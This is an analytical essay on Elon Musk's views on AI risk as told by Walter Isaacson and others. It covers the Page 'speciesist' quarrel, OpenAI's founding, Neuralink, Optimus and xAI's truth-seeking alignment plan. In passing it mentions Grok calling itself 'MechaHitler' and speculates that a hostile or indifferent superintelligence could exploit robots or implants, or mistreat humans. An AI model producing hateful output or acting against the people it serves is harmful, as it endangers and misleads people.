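The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them, and that ignoring an animal's pain because it is not human is a prejudice like racism. He was writing about animals on farms and in laboratories, but his principle would also cover a machine that could suffer or enjoy itself. This is the best case for Page, because if two minds feel the same things, it is hard to see why one should matter less for being made of silicon.

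However, Singer's principle doesn't justify the position Musk attributes to Page. It would give conscious machines moral consideration without reducing what people are owed, so killing eight billion people would be just as wrong, whatever came afterwards. Calling the change "the next stage of evolution" doesn't justify it either, since evolution explains which creatures survive, not which ones should. Page's argument also depends on machines being conscious, and there is no agreed test for that.

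In Isaacson's account, Musk's "pro-human" reply admits the charge and says he doesn't mind it, which is hardly an argument. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought such a reply could be enough. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, he denied that favouring humans is like racism. He argued that we already treat someone's being human as a reason to help them, and that we need no justification from outside humanity for doing so. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that things would go better without us. Williams thought the only thing left to ask a human who sided with the aliens was which side they were on, which is almost identical to Musk's question to Page about teams.

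A critic of Williams can reply that racists also ask people which side they are on. Williams's defence also creates a problem for Musk, because Williams thought that humans matter to humans and that it makes no sense to ask how much they matter to the universe. When Musk calls human consciousness a flicker of light, he is answering that question. Musk can still defend humanity out of loyalty, but then he has no reason to offer Page, who apparently didn't share the loyalty, or shared it less.

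Musk's curiosity also conflicts with his loyalty. Hetzner (2025) reported in July that Musk would want to be there to see what AI became, even if it turned out badly for humanity.

Musk could have made a better argument from the premise that nobody can tell whether an AI is conscious. If so, letting humans die out risks ending consciousness for good, while keeping them alive loses very little even if the machines are conscious. This argument requires no preference for humans, so even a follower of Singer could accept it. Musk does not use it against Page in any of these accounts. He came close in December 2026, when he said that nobody knew how robust digital intelligence would be and that humans should remain as a last safeguard, but he was talking about whether the machines would last, not whether they would feel anything.

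In December, the interviewer raised Page's question again, asking Musk why anyone should think human consciousness superior to an advanced AI's if people were not made in God's image. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) reports that Musk replied there was a "good chance" they were. He then turned to Tesla's humanoid robot, saying, "To Optimus, we are the gods." By that reasoning, Optimus is made in our image, as we may be in someone else's. This gives Page another reason to value the robot and doesn't justify Musk in ranking it below humans.

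Others have since openly adopted views like Page's. An SSC Podcast (2024) episode that discusses the quarrel quotes a website of the effective accelerationists, a loose movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. They write that they have "faith in the adaptation process" and hope to speed it up.

### 2013 or 2015

Isaacson dates the party to 2013. Metz and colleagues date it to July 2015, when Musk was celebrating his 44th birthday, and Musk told the jury that the exchange with Page took place in 2015. There could have been two such arguments, but both accounts describe a birthday party in Napa and the same unusual insult, so one date is probably wrong. The evidence favours 2015, the year given by reporters who spoke to two guests and by Musk under oath.

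The date matters because Isaacson writes that Musk was "therefore dismayed" to learn, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy DeepMind. If the party was in 2015, the quarrel cannot have caused his dismay, though his earlier late-night talks with Page might have. Musk's fears would also predate Page's insult, because by the summer of 2015 he had already tried to stop the sale, warned the public that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and, by his account, raised the risk with President Obama.

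A later date also makes the end of the friendship easier to understand. In the book, which Thier quotes on this point, the friendship ended because Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, for OpenAI, and "Larry felt betrayed and was really mad at me". Dawn reports that Musk repeated this in court, where he said that Page had refused to speak to him ever again. Someone who reads only the TIME excerpt could easily suppose that the argument about consciousness ended the friendship.

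If the quarrel was in 2013, Page stayed friends with Musk for about two years after calling him a speciesist, and lost patience only when Musk hired Sutskever away from him. If it was in 2015, everything happened within about six months. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, though both attended a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX on 14 August. Musk hired Sutskever later that year. Either way, the two men seem to have had different grievances. Page was angry about losing Sutskever, while Musk called the insult "the last straw". A few weeks after the July party, Musk had dinner with Sam Altman and discussed a laboratory to compete with Google.

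## How the book connects the fear to Musk's companies

Before he founded any AI company, Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. At the end of 2013, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to block the sale. Isaacson writes that they left a party in Los Angeles for an upstairs closet, where they spent an hour on Skype with Demis Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Google announced the purchase anyway in January 2014.

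Page agreed to create a safety council that included Musk. It met once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was worthless. Isaacson writes that Musk therefore began hosting dinners about how to counter Google, and in May 2015 he met President Obama alone, explained the risk and suggested regulation. Musk says that "Obama got it" but that he could tell Obama would not act.

Isaacson's order of events looks wrong. The New York Times reporters date the meeting at SpaceX to 14 August 2015, three months after Musk saw Obama. In May, Altman had emailed Musk, arguing that nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. The email came out during their later lawsuit. The useless council may have made Musk more determined, but he and Altman were discussing a rival laboratory before the council met.

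### OpenAI and the case for many AIs

In the TIME excerpt, Musk and Altman decide to found OpenAI at a small dinner in Palo Alto. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that there were many dinners that summer, that one of them "gets mythologized forever", and that a lot of people attended it.

Fortune reported that Musk told CNBC he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be. Google was closed and sought profit, so OpenAI would be a non-profit and publish its code. He and Altman also discussed whether a few AI systems under big corporations would be safer than a large number of independent ones, and chose the latter. Many people with systems of similar strength can check one another, but nobody can restrain a company with by far the strongest AI when the system goes wrong or its owners misuse it.

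The weakness of this plan is that each additional developer might be careless, and free code also reaches people who want to do harm. The blogger Scott Alexander made this case in "Should AI Be Open?" within days of OpenAI's launch in December 2015. A few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever discussed the essay in an email to Musk and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it, partly for no longer being open.

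Competition has not slowed AI companies down either. In an interview with Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and released by The Builders in October, Musk accepted that OpenAI, and then Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had sped up AI development. In TMTPost's Chinese translation, he calls this an unintended consequence.

Musk still wants AI developers to check one another. In *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in July 2026 Musk proposed that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety. He told Isaacson that each company should also let its competitors test a new model for a week before release, and fix the model if they found it could help someone build a nuclear weapon. This is more practical than his 2015 idea, but it relies on a handful of large companies, the arrangement he and Altman had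 rejected.

### Neuralink and the neural lace

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to make chips that connect the brain to computers. The safety rationale, according to Isaacson, was that tying AI closely to people would make it extend the will of individuals and keep it from developing goals of its own. In the chapter on Neuralink, Isaacson credits the idea to Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where people have a "neural lace" in their heads that links their thoughts to machines. Musk told Isaacson that when he first read Banks, he thought such a device might protect people from AI.

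Musk reasons that people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly, by talking or typing. With a fast enough connection, he argues, a person could direct an AI almost as quickly as they think.

But a faster connection doesn't change the brain itself. Someone who cannot follow a superintelligence's plans on a screen would probably not follow them through an implant, and a direct line into people's brains might be useful to a hostile system. Banks's novels don't help Musk's case much, because the neural lace gives humans no control over the Minds, the vast AIs that run nearly everything. His humans are safe because the Minds are kind. Musk himself now doubts that people could control a superintelligence. Neuralink's first patients, who are paralysed, use their implants to operate computers, which is a good reason to make the chips whether or not they protect anyone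 from AI.

### The break with OpenAI and the robots at Tesla

Isaacson writes that Musk broke with OpenAI in 2018 because he was determined to develop AI at his own companies. Musk tried to persuade Altman to fold OpenAI into Tesla. The team refused, and Altman took over and started a for-profit arm, which raised money from Microsoft and others.

Three years earlier, Musk had wanted an AI "not controlled by any one person or corporation". But emails that OpenAI released in 2024 show him arguing that only Tesla, the corporation he ran, could hope to compete with Google. OpenAI also says that in 2017 he asked for a majority stake in a for-profit version of the laboratory, control of its first board and the job of chief executive. Musk was right that a charity could not raise enough money to keep up with Google, as Altman soon showed by creating the for-profit arm. But his proposals would still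 have put one man, himself, in control of the AI.

Isaacson writes that Musk built rival AI teams after his break with OpenAI. He lists Neuralink, the humanoid robot Optimus and Dojo, a supercomputer for training AI on video, and says the break also spurred Musk's obsession with self-driving cars. This account oversimplifies the timing, because Neuralink was already two years old and Musk had announced in 2016 that every new Tesla would have the hardware to drive itself.

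These projects also do not clearly make AI safer. Isaacson's chapter on Optimus traces Musk's interest in humanoid robots to his fear of AI, and treats a robot that obeyed Asimov's laws as the ultimate example of safe AI. When Musk introduced Optimus in 2021, he said people would be able to run away from it and probably overpower it. Those limits make sense for a household robot, but they do not protect people from a dangerous system that someone else builds.

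Optimus might even make such a system more dangerous. Musk told Isaacson on The Builders, in Huxiu's translation, that whales and dolphins are intelligent but cannot change the world because they have no hands. He also said that AI will become vastly more productive once it has robots to work with. A hostile AI could also do more with robots.

### What Twitter was for

Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and he told Isaacson that its value for training AI was "a side benefit, actually, that I realized only after the purchase". The site held more than a trillion posts and gained 500 million a day. Tesla's cars were also sending in 160 billion frames of video a day, so Musk had text that could teach a machine to talk and video that could teach it to move around.

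In January 2023, Musk held late-night meetings at Twitter about charging outsiders for access to its posts. "It's a monetization opportunity," he told the engineers. Restricting access would also hinder Google and Microsoft, but that would improve safety only if their AI is more dangerous than Musk's.

Musk later found a larger purpose for Twitter too, saying it could help preserve civilisation long enough for humans to settle other planets. Isaacson did not believe him. Twitter is the book's clearest case of Musk buying something first and finding its mission afterwards, and Isaacson deserves credit for reporting it that way.

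### The conversation by the pool

By the spring of 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and Google was answering with a chatbot called Bard. Isaacson writes that Musk worried such systems might absorb what he called the "woke-mind virus", turn hostile to humans, or fill Twitter with lies and scams. The fear of hostile AI is the only one of these that Hassabis had given him in 2012.

In February Musk summoned Altman to Twitter and told him to bring OpenAI's founding documents. He demanded to know how a non-profit built on donations could legally become a business that made millions. Altman said the change was legitimate and that he held no shares. He offered Musk shares, but Musk declined.

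A few weeks later Musk invited Isaacson to Austin for the conversation by the pool. Musk said he kept wrestling with the question "What can be done to make AI safe?" He talked about machines that could teach themselves and improve their own code, and about the singularity, the point at which AI would race ahead without people. He was silent for a long time after saying, "That could happen sooner than we expected."

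Musk finally said, "I can't just sit around and do nothing." He wondered whether Twitter was worth so much of his attention with AI on the way. He decided he should get SpaceX's Starship rocket launched and make AI safe. "That's why I'm starting an AI company," he added. By Isaacson's count, this would be the sixth company Musk was running.

The company was xAI, which Musk had registered in Nevada on 9 March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. Critics pointed out that a pause would have given him time to catch up. He could reasonably have preferred a pause and considered his own laboratory the second-best option, but he was asking others to stop work he was about to begin.

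### Whether a curious AI would look after people

In April 2023 Musk gave three goals to Igor Babuschkin, whom he had recruited to xAI. The first two were a tool that could write code and a politically neutral competitor to ChatGPT. The third was an AI that could reason and would pursue truth above everything else, which Musk thought would make it safe.

Musk argues that an AI whose main goal is to understand the universe would be curious about whatever is interesting in it. It would find people far more interesting than bare rock, so it would lose something by letting them die out. A truth-seeking AI, he told Isaacson, would "want to preserve humanity, because we are an interesting part of the universe". On The Builders he added that humanity would be even more interesting if it were spread over several planets.

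One advantage of this plan is that nobody has to write a complete list of human values, which people have never agreed on. It also doesn't depend on the AI obeying people, so in principle it could still work after they lose control.

However, an AI could find humans interesting and still treat them badly. Scott Alexander made this objection in "Contra the xAI Alignment Plan", published in July 2023, the month Musk announced xAI. Biologists find fruit flies fascinating, but they breed them by the million, damage their genes and throw them away. A curious superintelligence might learn more from frightened people than from contented ones. It might need only a few thousand people, or a good simulation, and it might find a more interesting use for the Earth.

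xAI would also have to make the AI curious in the first place, and developers cannot reliably give their systems the goals they want. In July 2025, after xAI had told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised.

Isaacson doesn't raise these objections in the TIME excerpt. Instead, he likens Musk's plan to the search for the ultimate question in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the "formative (perhaps too formative?)" book of Musk's childhood. The comparison weakens Musk's case more than Isaacson suggests. The beings who ordered the Earth as a computer to find the question still want it after the Earth is destroyed, and they think it may be in Arthur Dent's brain. Although they find him extremely interesting, they offer to buy his brain to dice it.

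### Chimpanzees

When Isaacson asked Musk on The Builders whether people would end up taking orders from machines, Musk compared people to chimpanzees. Huxiu's version puts the chimpanzees in a nature reserve, TMTPost's puts them in the jungle, and a Chinese summary of the interview puts them in a forest. Chimpanzees in an ordinary forest depend on nobody wanting the land, because they lack the protection a reserve gives.

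People have long been curious about chimpanzees. Jane Goodall watched them for decades and campaigned to save them. American laboratories infected them with hepatitis, and NASA put two into space. Farmers, loggers and hunters, most of whom had nothing against chimpanzees, helped make them endangered. If a superintelligence treated us as we have treated chimpanzees, some people would live well in its reserves, but most would be in trouble.

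The comparison also fits badly with the argument for truth-seeking AI. In TMTPost's translation, Musk says a superintelligence would probably not care about people at all, but a few minutes earlier he said a curious one would want to help them along and see what became of them. In Huxiu's translation, he says only that it might not care about ruling them, which is easier to reconcile with curiosity. Either way, he doesn't explain why an AI that ignored humans would avoid harming them by accident.

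### Fear, resentment and control

In the TIME excerpt, Isaacson gives several of Musk's motives for founding xAI without ranking them. Musk wanted to come to the rescue, as he usually does, and he resented being "left out of the fray" after starting and funding OpenAI. He also plainly enjoyed the rivalry, and told Isaacson that Tesla would win if it and OpenAI swapped jobs.

The best evidence that Musk's fear is real is that it came before the businesses it might have helped. He was warning people about AI in 2014, when he had no AI laboratory to promote, and he then gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars without receiving shares. Altman, who had little reason to flatter him, told the journalist Kara Swisher in 2023 that Musk was "a jerk" but added, "I think he does really care".

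Isaacson thinks that when Musk talked about missions, he "believed he believed it". This is a little different from saying that Musk believed it, because a person can be honest about a noble motive and still fail to notice how often it gives him a reason to do what he wanted to do anyway.

How Musk has spent his time counts against the view that fear drives him. People do neglect things that frighten them, but Musk had told Isaacson by the pool in 2023 that he needed to focus on making AI safe. In TMTPost's translation of the Builders interview, he describes xAI in its early days as a side job, or even a side job to a side job, and says that the election and the government then took up a whole year. Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, reports him as saying that he should have returned to his companies from Washington and "focused on AI a little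 sooner".

People have also complained about safety at xAI itself. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thezvi mentions discussions of safety, "or the lack thereof", at the company.

OpenAI's lawyers offered the jury a simpler explanation at the trial in the spring of 2026. They argued that Musk was willing to let OpenAI make a profit as long as he controlled it, left when he could not have control, and sued only once he owned a competitor. KQED's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) reports that Altman won the case in May. Musk's legal defeat does not show that he was never afraid of AI.

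The lawyers' account and Isaacson's are compatible. Musk can be afraid of AI and also think that he is the only person who should be trusted with it. That would explain why he wanted to keep DeepMind from Page, make OpenAI part of Tesla and run xAI himself. Fear accounts for his urgency in each case, but not for his view that he was the safest owner.

### Participant or bystander

Musk merged xAI with X (formerly Twitter) and made the combined company part of SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX, which he founded to protect humanity from disasters on Earth, now also develops AI, which he thinks might cause such a disaster.

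Musk told Isaacson in the Builders interview that AI might still threaten humanity's existence. According to the Chinese translations, he said he could not stop it, so he had to choose between taking part and watching. Taking part, he said, was more interesting and might let him steer AI in a good direction.

He had other choices. He could have paid for safety research without building ever more powerful models, or kept pressing governments for the regulation he had suggested to Obama. Altman had also made much the same argument to him in May 2015, and anyone with enough money for a laboratory can use it. Isaacson has noticed this, and in the Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), a November conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, he describes AI's innovators as feeling trapped in a race that none of them can pause.

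Musk and Altman remain on bad terms. Welch (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully'*, reports that Altman would "of course" still work with Musk, while Musk told Isaacson that it was impossible to talk to Altman about having their companies test each other's models. Musk may be getting on better with Page. He told the jury in April that Page refused ever to speak to him again, but in the interview with Isaacson, recorded on 6 August, he said, in TMTPost's translation, that he had seen Page the weekend before.
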